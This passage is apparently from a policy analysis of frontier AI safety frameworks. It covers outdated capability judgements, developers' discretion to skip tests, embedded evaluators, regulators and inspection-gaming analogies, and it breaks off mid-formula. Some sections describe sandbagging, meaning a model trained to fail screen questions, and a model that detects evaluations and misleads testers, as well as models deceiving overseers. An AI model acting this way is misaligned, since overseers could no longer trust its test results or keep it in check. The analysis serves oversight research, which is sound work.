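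The argument combines two claims that go out of date at different rates. Better answers from a model do not make fissile material easier to obtain, so a judgement based on that physical barrier can last longer than one based on a weak test score. The need for classified work, however, is one reason OpenAI cannot measure the danger well, and it does not show how far away the danger is. OpenAI says it will work with national security officials on how to assess these risks, and they could run tests that the company cannot.

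The argument fits radiological weapons poorly because they spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so the secrecy of bomb designs and the scarcity of fissile material are much weaker barriers. Radiological weapons were also the only domain in which Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift from Amazon's model. OpenAI gives nuclear risks priority because they are likely to be far more severe. That is a reasonable way to order research, but a weaker reason to place both kinds of weapon in the same lower tier. Anthropic's threshold table has narrowed similarly. In May 2025 it covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon, but the weapons rows in the July 2026 version list only chemical and biological ones.

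OpenAI also split its former model autonomy category. It kept AI self-improvement as a Tracked Category and made two other abilities Research Categories: long-range autonomy, which means carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, and autonomous replication, which means surviving, copying itself and acquiring resources. OpenAI said its threat models for these two were not yet mature enough. Undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers or planting flaws in security code, also became a Research Category.

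An outdated judgement about one domain can leave another unprotected. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, cyberattack was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. If OpenAI had wrongly judged a model to be below High in cybersecurity, it could also have left out protections against the model acting on its own.

By 2026, the three companies were giving these risks more attention. Google DeepMind expanded its framework in September 2025 to cover models that might interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down. Anthropic's July 2026 table includes a row on misaligned systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets three tiers for loss of control, though the company calls them exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

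The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows that autonomous behaviour can cause real harm before a developer has a mature way to measure it. The incident does not establish that the models had crossed a particular autonomy threshold, or that a higher ranking in 2025 would have prevented the breach.

### Judgements that held up

Some judgements from the same period lasted much longer. In April 2025, OpenAI said that none of its models were at the Critical level in any category. This remained its assessment for cybersecurity for almost 16 months, until it could no longer rule out Critical for Astra. The judgement has lasted even longer for biology, where OpenAI rated the GPT-6.2 models of November 2026 High rather than Critical. Anthropic likewise judged Mythos 5 to be below its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in June 2026.

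These judgements concern the upper thresholds. The models were more doublings away from those, so the expiry formula would also predict that the judgements would last longer. But most of the evidence that they held comes from the developers themselves, and the record would look the same if a developer's tests had missed a Critical capability.

OpenAI's April 2025 judgement about lower-level biological risk has some independent support. Only three months later, OpenAI began treating a system as High in biology. But the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit to novices from the leading models of that summer, though it was too small to exclude a moderate effect. The April judgement may therefore have remained true after OpenAI reasonably stopped relying on it.

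These cases show that a single review interval for every domain would be wasteful. A developer should recheck a fast-moving domain within weeks or months if the margin is narrow, but can wait longer where the margin is wide or a physical barrier limits the harm. The cases are not enough to estimate a failure rate, because they involve a handful of judgements by companies whose models improved at the same time and for similar reasons. Several of the judgements were also about definitions or measurement rather than a model's distance from a threshold.

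### Models derived from a cleared model

OpenAI's exemption for versions that it distils, fine-tunes or quantises from a model below the High threshold extends an old judgement to new products.

The presumption is strongest for quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision to make it cheaper to run. Quantisation normally leaves the model's abilities the same or slightly worse. In distillation, a developer trains a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another. The new model is usually no more capable than the one it imitates, unless it also learns from other material.

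Fine-tuning is different because it is often meant to make a model better at something. A version trained on laboratory records could improve at biology while its general scores barely change. Goldman and Kahn reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised the company's framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, though he was glad overall that the company had updated it.

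The practical argument for the exemption is that a developer may produce many small variants, and assessing each in depth would take experts away from new models that are more likely to be dangerous. An automated screen in the domain most affected by the fine-tuning would take much less expert time and could reveal a significant rise in capability, which would end the exemption.

Small gains can also accumulate from one version to the next. Five successive gains of 15% would use up one doubling of the original margin (1.15⁵ ≈ 2). OpenAI's framework does not specify whether a version of a version still counts as derived from the model the company assessed, or how much total change ends the exemption. Anthropic's former policy avoided this problem by measuring progress from the last comprehensive assessment.

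A judgement can also go out of date for a variant that is no more capable than its parent, because better tools and prompting methods can help people get more from both. A developer that clears a model in January with an expiry date in June should therefore give a variant released in May the same June date. If it starts a new period with each variant, it can keep extending the original judgement without testing whether it is still true.

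## Who decides that a model is not near a threshold, and who can check?

The company that built a model usually decides whether an earlier judgement about it still holds. It also makes most of the other decisions that can end testing early. Regulators and outside evaluators have gained new ways to question a developer's tests since 2025, but not all of them can question a decision to skip a test.

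### Decisions that can end testing

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework and the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the developer makes at least five such decisions.

| Decision | Operative words | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Does the framework cover this model? | A "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold (OpenAI) | The Safety Advisory Group has the final say in unclear cases |
| Is it far ahead of earlier models? | "Significantly more capable" (Anthropic) | Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Officer settles questions of interpretation |
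| Does a score below the trigger settle the matter? | The group "may conclude" that it does (OpenAI) | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Is a Deep Dive necessary? | If the group "needs additional evidence" (OpenAI) | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Should outsiders test the model? | "If we deem" that it warrants deeper testing (OpenAI) | OpenAI |

A program can check whether a model reached its trigger score, but staff choose the tests and set the trigger, and the Safety Advisory Group can give a result less weight if it doubts the method.

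Even when automated scores suggest that a model may be at or close to Critical, OpenAI's highest threshold, the group still "retains discretion" over when to order a Deep Dive.

Anthropic's earlier policy defined "notably more capable" partly by a number, but "significantly more capable" has no numerical definition. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model used only by its own staff could pose significantly greater risks. If it never makes that determination, the deadline never applies. Anthropic has given up this discretion in one case. Its Risk Reports must cover any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

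Several of these decisions come one after another, so small chances of error add up. Suppose a dangerous model gets a deep assessment only if the developer makes four decisions correctly, and the developer is right 95% of the time on each. If the errors are independent, the model gets that assessment only 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Outside reviewers who corrected every mistake in the last two decisions would raise that to about 90% (0.95²), but they couldn't correct mistakes in the first two, where the developer may decide that a model needs no testing at all.

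### Three disputed releases

On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the safety testing report that developers usually publish with a new model. The company said this was because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. A day later, in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it promised to publish its findings "with each frontier model release". The promise covered only frontier models, so it did not commit OpenAI to publishing findings that outsiders could use to check whether GPT-4.1 was one.

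OpenAI later argued that GPT-4.1 was no more intelligent than its o3 model. That is a reasonable basis for skipping a deep assessment of GPT-4.1 if o3 has had one and GPT-4.1 is not ahead of o3 in any risk domain. But a comparison of general intelligence cannot show that GPT-4.1 is not ahead in a particular domain, and OpenAI published no system card for it, so outsiders had no results for each domain to check.

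Google's dispute was about the gap of about three weeks between releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, in late March 2025, and publishing its model card, Google's version of a system card. Google said that the first release was experimental, that it had tested the model beforehand, and that the card would come with general availability. But the public was already using the model and was exposed to any risks it posed, so calling the release experimental only delayed outside scrutiny.

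Neither case proves that a company skipped a dangerous-capability test, because a developer can test a model and publish nothing.

The third dispute was about safeguards. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without protections that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, but said the protections applied only to a model that also had long-range autonomy. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex did not, and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

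OpenAI's framework partly supports both readings. Among the safeguards for a model at the High level in cybersecurity, it lists protection against misalignment during large-scale internal use, with no condition attached. The condition appears in the next column, which describes how such a model could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. This placement favours the Midas Project's reading. But OpenAI's reading fits the safeguard's purpose better, because a model that cannot act alone for long is less able to escape control.

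Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI left out a safeguard because it found that the model lacked this ability. But long-range autonomy was still a Research Category, and OpenAI itself said that measurement in this area was still under development. Anthropic's former rule for comprehensive assessments would have resolved that kind of doubt in favor of safeguards.

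### What judgement can add

A fixed rule can make testing worse. Anthropic's first policy required an evaluation every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round three days late and that its staff had used the extra time to improve their elicitation. It had also replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with ones it considered better, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and extended the interval to six months.

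Both departures were small, and Anthropic was judging its own conduct. Still, a developer that had strictly followed the rule would have tested on time with weaker methods. Fixed trigger scores similarly become outdated as models saturate the tests they are based on.

Judgement can also lead to more scrutiny than the rules require. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, so its policy did not require a detailed case about the risks of misalignment. But ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold had come to depend on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for all models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

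Anthropic also gave METR an unredacted copy. METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's decisions about what to remove from the public version and tried to mark where its own conclusions rested on evidence that readers could not see.

### Pressure to find that a model is not near

A developer that finds a model may be near a threshold has to spend expert time on it and perhaps delay its release, while finding that the model is not near has no immediate downside. A company that counts only part of the possible harm will wait for stronger evidence of danger than one that counts all of it, even if its staff apply that standard sincerely.

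Short schedules add to the pressure. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the 2025 framework followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, who was responsible for OpenAI's preparedness work, said that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Automated tests save time, but a team with only days left before a release has more reason to conclude that a slow investigation is unnecessary.

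A decision to skip a test is also hard to review. When a developer runs a test, outsiders can examine the questions, transcripts and marking, and may be able to repeat it, but a skipped test may leave them only a short note of the developer's reasons. The developer could make its decision easier to check by recording its estimate of the probability of danger, the evidence for that estimate and the date the estimate expires.

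Employees are well placed to notice a missing test. OpenAI documents its Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary or report a possible violation. Anthropic shares each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees. These arrangements work only if employees feel safe using them.

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees in October 2026 for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear could make problems harder to find, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

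### Which checks reach a skipped test?

The table compares the main external checks on developers. The two most useful questions about each check are whether outsiders can request a test the developer didn't run and whether the developer can refuse.

| Check | What outsiders examine | Can it reach a decision not to test? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents and, if necessary, the model | Yes |
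| California's SB 53 | Whether a developer follows its published framework | Yes, if the framework required the test |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The developer's practices, once a year | Only if auditors may question its reasons |
| External review of Anthropic's Risk Reports | The report, with few or no redactions | In part, since reviewers can call the evidence insufficient |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Internal tools and conversations with staff | Yes, but it cannot order a test |
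| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Agreed questions about alignment and monitoring | Only in part, and not for biology or cyberattack thresholds |
| White House accord | Whatever a company and its evaluator agree on | Only if the company agrees |

### What regulators can demand

The European Commission has the broadest powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and, if those are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. A developer cannot block this by deciding that a model needs no testing. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission must first suspect that something is missing, and it needs the same scarce specialists as the developers.

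California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the law, so the Midas Project could make its allegation but not take it to court. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about half the cost of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest mistake about a model's distance from a threshold would probably not break any rule.

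Such a law also gives companies a reason to write their frameworks loosely. If OpenAI had made every Deep Dive compulsory above a certain score, California could in principle penalise it for skipping one, but under the present wording the state would have to show that the Safety Advisory Group misused its discretion. Both companies now address legal requirements in documents separate from their main safety policies, so a promise made only in the voluntary policy may be harder to enforce.

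California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major developer has identified. The allegations concern how OpenAI contained and monitored its models during testing, not whether it judged them to be near a threshold.

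The case also shows how difficult it can be to obtain a company's records. Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. The complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), accuses OpenAI of answering with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, and no court has ruled on the dispute. The dispute began only after a serious incident, but a wrongly skipped test may not lead to one for months or years.

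Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. An advantage of these audits is that they can begin without anyone suspecting a problem. Their usefulness for reviewing skipped tests will depend on what auditors are allowed to examine. An auditor who only checks whether a company followed its framework could confirm that the right committee decided against a test without assessing whether the decision was sound.

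### External review at Anthropic

Anthropic already commissions a similar review. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed the main procedures in its policy, but not whether its conclusions were right.

External review of the Risk Reports goes further. Reviewers receive a version with almost nothing removed and publish their opinion of its reasoning, including whether it contains enough information to assess the risks. They can therefore object to a missing test. In its first such review, of a pilot report in 2025, METR (2025) also saw a draft critique by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. Such internal critiques can reveal doubts that the final report leaves out.

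However, Anthropic must commission a full review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. So if Anthropic finds that no model has crossed that threshold, it has no duty to have that finding reviewed. The one safeguard is that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside its board, can request a review at any time and must approve the reviewers.

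Anthropic has sought more review than this minimum. METR published reviews of the section on automated research in the February 2026 report and of the sections on misalignment and automated research in the August report. Its two reviews of the August report appeared on 20 October and 5 November. Because Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model, a reviewer may judge a decision long after the model's release.

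### Evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI described third-party assessments in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence to them. Such assessments work well when a developer has made a claim and published its evidence, but they help less when the developer has decided there is nothing to investigate. An evaluator working inside the company could ask about such decisions. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to have evaluators work inside his company. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

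Anthropic went first in October, when it gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools like that of its own risk teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Staff may talk to the researchers as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

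This is the strongest voluntary check on a decision not to test, because the researchers can ask who made it and why. It may be less useful in biology. METR is the only organisation with this level of access, and its published reviews of the Risk Reports concern automated research and misalignment. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, where evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Outside specialists in biological risk may therefore have the least freedom to report that a biological test was missing.

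OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
- **Goodfire** will study models' internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
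- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.

None of these projects assesses whether a model has reached a biology or cyberattack threshold. Transluce's study of coverage comes closest to addressing skipped tests because it can identify which tests are missing, but only among alignment tests. Transluce and OpenAI also plan to run a longer assessment in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

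Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls well short of Altman's pledge. He objected in particular that nobody would check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. METR's project is also narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

Assessors also have limited access to staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She added that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, who can help outsiders find what they have overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships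 with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions. For example, if an employee mentioned that OpenAI had dropped a planned test, Apollo might be unable to report this directly, but readers could still learn that something was missing.

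An evaluator's independence also depends on its financial ties to the company it assesses. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture has staff and resources that a small non-profit lacks, but it also has more business to lose if it writes a critical report.

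### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company can still decide which questions its evaluator may ask. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI counts its embedded assessments towards the pledge.

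Even a government institute's voluntary access to a model can end before it has finished testing. When AISI tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way around the model's refusals that works on many kinds of dangerous request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had only OpenAI's assurance that the fix worked.

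## What happens when inspectors target by risk?

Government inspectors cannot visit every factory, so many agencies send them where the risk seems highest. Economists have measured the effects of this targeting, sometimes with randomised trials, and they have done so more directly than anyone has for tiered testing of AI models. Their studies give good reasons to target, but they also show people making a site look safer on the days it is checked.

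### Injuries at American workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA ran a programme that chose sites by their reported injury rates. Each year it put the roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary list. When a local office could not visit every site on a list, software picked some at random, which let researchers compare similar workplaces with and without an inspection.

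Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* gives a more cautious account of the same trial. In the analysis the researchers specified in advance, each inspection prevented 0.8 injuries over four years, a reduction of 4%, and the result just missed statistical significance. That estimate is probably too low because it doesn't adjust for OSHA's later inspections of some comparison workplaces.

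The inspections look worthwhile even at the lower estimate. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, and Johnson and colleagues put the social cost of a serious injury at about $53,500, so preventing 0.8 injuries saves about $43,000. This comparison leaves out whatever employers spent on fines and improvements.

Johnson and colleagues then estimated how many injuries OSHA could have prevented with the same number of inspections but a different rule for choosing workplaces. Inspecting the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most injuries could have prevented up to twice as many as OSHA actually did. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. The benefits were similar when the researchers used only data OSHA would have had at the time. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), they put the gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured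 workers over a decade.

OSHA's targeting rule used two-year-old injury rates, and a bad record does not guarantee that a workplace is still dangerous or that its managers will respond to a visit. AI developers can make the same mistake if they use an earlier model's results to choose which domains to assess in depth.

Targeting inspections by predicted injuries worked almost as well as targeting them by predicted benefit, presumably because a workplace with many injuries has more to prevent. This finding applies less well to AI models, because ranking them by risk alone would send experts to some that need safeguards rather than another test.

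### Pollution inspections in Gujarat

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether inspectors in the Indian state of Gujarat choose well which plants to visit without a formula. The experiment covered 960 industrial plants, according to J-PAL's summary. The state's pollution regulator doubled the inspection rate for some of them and assigned the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly more often than the others.

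Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator normally allocated its visits. It visited half of the plants less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a statistical model fitted to the experiment, they estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. An earlier version of the paper found that the random visits imposed only about half the cost on plants, because they were less likely to reach the extreme polluters.

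The regulator achieved this even though it had poor information about plants' pollution. This somewhat supports leaving room for expert judgement, as OpenAI does when its Safety Advisory Group decides whether to order a Deep Dive. But Gujarat's inspectors were judging other people's factories. An AI company deciding which of its own models deserve scrutiny has an inspector's knowledge, but it also has a plant owner's interest in avoiding scrutiny.

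Random visits that do little for compliance can still show how much the normal method misses.

### Cleaner air on monitored days

When inspectors choose sites by a risk score, the people responsible for those sites have a reason to lower the score, and reducing the real risk is only one way to do that. They have a similar incentive when they know which days will count.

To save money, the US Environmental Protection Agency lets many monitoring sites measure particle pollution only every sixth day, and it publishes the dates in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings to check the other five days. The main analysis covered 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013.

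| Where or when | Extra pollution on unmonitored days |
|---|---|
| Sites monitored every sixth day | 1.6% |
| The same kind of site, after a month above the annual standard | Over 7% |
| The same kind of site, when pollution had been far below the standard | None detected |
| Sites monitored every third day | Under 0.3%, not significant |
| Sites monitored daily | None detected |
| Monitors for hazardous pollutants with no standard to meet, mostly on the six-day schedule | None detected |

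When a site closed, pollution rose on the days when it would have been monitoring and hardly changed on the others. Weather and traffic do not follow a six-day cycle, so the most likely explanation is that someone had been deliberately holding pollution down while the monitor was running.

Zou suspects that local governments played a part. On monitored days, they were 10% more likely to issue warnings urging residents to drive less and save energy. The increase amounts to only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so warnings probably do not explain the whole gap.

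The gap is small on average, but it was widest where it could affect whether a county was found in compliance. Suppose a county's air contains 15.5 units of fine particles on unmonitored days and 14.5 on monitored ones. Its true average is about 15.3, above the annual standard of 15 that applied at the time, but its official record shows compliance. The standard applied to a three-year average, so the county would have to sustain this pattern. AI developers face the same temptation near a capability threshold, where a low score benefits them most.

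Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. An AI model that detects an evaluation could mislead testers in a similar way, even if its developer never intended it.

### What limits gaming

OSHA's programme gave employers a clear motive to underreport injuries. According to Johnson and colleagues, an injury rate just above the cutoff for an inspection list raised the chance of an inspection by about 31 percentage points. If employers had been underreporting to stay off the list, many would have reported rates just below the cutoff, but the researchers found no such cluster.

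OSHA's injury-rate cutoffs for inspection usually changed from year to year and applied to injuries from two years before, so an employer could not easily aim below them. OSHA also audited a random sample of employers against their injury logs and imposed large fines for inaccurate reports. Each year it added some workplaces to its inspection list because they had reported very low rates or had not replied. OSHA's 2025 rules still list rates "markedly below industry averages" among the grounds for an inspection (Claims Journal, 2025).

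A simple calculation shows how these measures work together. Cheating pays if:

(fall in the chance of inspection × cost of an inspection) > cost of faking the score + (chance of an audit × fine)

Suppose an inspection would cost an employer $10,000. Getting under the cutoff is then worth about $3,100. If altering the records costs nothing and the chance of an audit is 5%, the fine has to exceed $62,000 to remove the gain.

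The same calculation is less encouraging for AI. A developer that misreported a score to avoid a trial like that of Hong and colleagues would save more than California's maximum fine for one violation. The fine alone would not deter it, even if the state were certain to catch it, but damage to its reputation might.

The missing cluster is also weaker evidence of honesty than it seems. A cluster would reveal employers who aimed just below a cutoff, but not those who had always left injuries out. Employers also may not have known the cutoffs, and those just above them did not become safer in response to the greater threat of inspection. The Center for Progressive Reform argues that targeting by injury rate alone misses firms whose rates are low because of inaccurate reporting. AI developers, unlike these employers, know the trigger score and usually set it themselves.

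Some measures are harder to fake than others. Johnson and colleagues cite research showing that employers report amputations quite accurately but are more likely to misreport hearing loss. Partly for this reason, they focused on injuries serious enough to keep people away from work.

In a dangerous-capability test, a low score is the suspicious result, and it is easier to fake than a high one, just as a student can always fail an exam on purpose. A developer's commercial benchmarks offer a partial check, because the company wants those scores to be high. If a model is far better than its predecessor at programming but no better at finding security flaws, inspectors should investigate the difference.

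Inspectors also need a rule for missing results. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou examined whether air monitors stopped working when pollution was expected to be high. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days when officials had forecast bad air. After testing more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

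The federal Acid Rain Program removed most of the reason to do this. When a power plant's data was less complete than required, regulators filled the gap with the highest recent reading, according to an interview with Zou for Resources for the Future. Plants then had more to lose from a missing reading than from an ordinary one, and data compliance was very high. A safety framework could similarly count a skipped or invalid screen as a flag. Anthropic's former rule for cases of doubt was similar, but it applied only in the second tier.

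In another study in Gujarat, *Truth telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo and colleagues found that auditors misreported plants' emissions more often when the firm chose and paid them than when they were independent. This supports the evaluators who want embedded assessors to have no other significant business with the AI companies they examine.

### Sites that inspectors rate as low risk

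Even if nobody cheats, inspectors who concentrate on high-risk sites may inspect other sites too little. The Labor Department's inspector general examined OSHA's programme for August 2010 to September 2011, which relied on injury data from 2008. The resulting report, *OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting Program Has Limitations on Targeting and Inspecting High-Risk Worksites* (2012), found that the programme left out some of the industries and worksites with the most serious injuries.

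Black and Baldwin (2012), in *When risk-based regulation aims low*, worked with four environmental regulators in the United Kingdom and Ireland to study how they handled sites rated low-risk. They point out that "low risk" in practice means low priority. An agency may label only as many sites high-risk as its staff can handle. An AI developer with enough experts for five deep assessments could likewise choose trigger scores that flag about five models.

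Black and Baldwin distinguish sites that could do little harm under any circumstances from sites that are safe only because they are well managed. The second kind can become dangerous if managers grow complacent or leave. Similarly, an AI model that scores low on a dangerous-capability test because it lacks the knowledge is safer than one that scores low because it refuses to answer.

Small risks can also add up. A single farm that washes a little effluent into a river does almost no damage, but thousands of such farms can pollute it badly. A regulator that scores each farm separately will rate them all low and may overlook their combined pollution.

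The regulators mostly used the same methods at low-rated sites as elsewhere, only less often or less intensively. Staff thought they were generally good at noticing when a site's risk had changed, but many also said this was very challenging and that they often learned of a change from a complaint. An AI model's dangerous capability may not produce complaints until somebody has used it.

Regulators might lose little by inspecting stable sites even less often. Black and Baldwin cite research suggesting that inspections can have little effect on compliance, and that compliance does not deteriorate much faster when inspections are further apart. The case for skipping AI tests is weaker, because models' abilities change much faster than the equipment at an oil depot or a dry cleaner.

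### Small steps between AI releases

The farms have a close parallel in AI releases. Suppose a developer assesses a model in depth whenever it has at least four times the effective compute of the one before. The developer assesses model A in depth, then releases three more models, each with three times the effective compute of the one before.

| Model | Compared with the previous model | Compared with A | Deep assessment if the developer compares with the previous model | Deep assessment if it compares with the last one assessed in depth |
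|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3 times | 3 times | No | No |
| C | 3 times | 9 times | No | Yes |
| D | 3 times | 27 times | No | No, because D is only 3 times C |

Under the first rule, model D has 27 times the effective compute of the last model that experts examined, yet the developer has followed its policy throughout. Anthropic's rule from 2024 to 2025 prevented this because its baseline was the last comprehensively assessed model.

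That baseline is not enough by itself. If a capability threshold lies at 16 times A's effective compute, D is past it, yet neither rule requires a deep assessment of D. But with Anthropic's baseline, experts examine C, and the developer should see from their forecast of further progress that it needs to add safeguards before releasing D.

This can happen without anyone intending it, because a company that releases improvements as soon as they are ready will naturally take small steps. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports now limit how long unexamined gains can accumulate.

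### Other ways past a screen

Improving models in small steps does not let a developer evade a fixed trigger score, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind uses, because the developer compares every model with the same number. But a fixed trigger does give the developer a reason to manipulate the score.

Training a model on the screen's tasks would normally raise its score and cause a false alarm, but a developer could instead train it to refuse or fail those questions while leaving the underlying ability intact. If a model answers 66 of 100 questions correctly and the trigger is 60, teaching it to fail seven of those 66 would keep it below the trigger. Questions the training team has never seen would reveal the hidden ability, unless the model had learned to fail the whole subject.

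Under a rule that compares models with one another, training on the test tasks can instead make a new model's advance look smaller than it is. This happens when the older model was trained on them and the new one was not.

A developer can also avoid the screen by deciding that a model is not a frontier model, or keep the score down by putting little effort into elicitation. Weak elicitation may be the hardest of these to challenge, because a company can truthfully say that it ran the test and had limited time.

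The disputes over GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro do not show whether either company chose a label to avoid a test, or whether any developer has deliberately used the other openings. Zou could detect gaming because a satellite measured the air on days when the official monitors were off, but outsiders rarely have an independent measurement of a model that its developer decided not to test.

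## How much testing should every domain get regardless?

Baseline coverage, meaning minimum testing in every domain, would make it harder for a developer to avoid a test by calling it unnecessary. But it takes staff and money away from testing models near a threshold. How much a developer should spend on it depends mainly on how accurately it can estimate a model's distance from a threshold. EU rules now set a minimum for four risks, while California and New York let the developer choose which tests to run.

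### The case for concentration and the case for a baseline

Suppose a developer has 100 units to divide among five domains, and a deep assessment takes 50, as in the 20-pair example. An equal split would give each domain 20 units, too few for a deep assessment. All five results would be too weak to settle a close case, and in domains far from a threshold, even a strong result probably wouldn't change the developer's decision. A shallow test can also do harm if people mistake a low score for proof of safety.

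The argument for testing every domain at least a little is that an estimate of how far a model is from a safety threshold can be wrong or out of date, and a developer that stops testing a domain loses its best chance of finding out. The first few tests in a domain also tend to reveal more than the last few, so a developer can usually move some effort out of a heavily tested domain without learning much less about it.

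### One budget, five domains

Suppose the model has a 4% chance of being over the threshold in each of two domains. In the other three, the developer estimates that capability would have to double three times to reach the threshold. If the uncertainty is one doubling, as in the expiry example, the chance of being over is 0.13% in each of these three.

Suppose also that every 20 units spent in a domain halve the chance of missing a dangerous capability there. If the developer spends x units, its chance of finding the capability is:

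1 − 0.5^(x/20)

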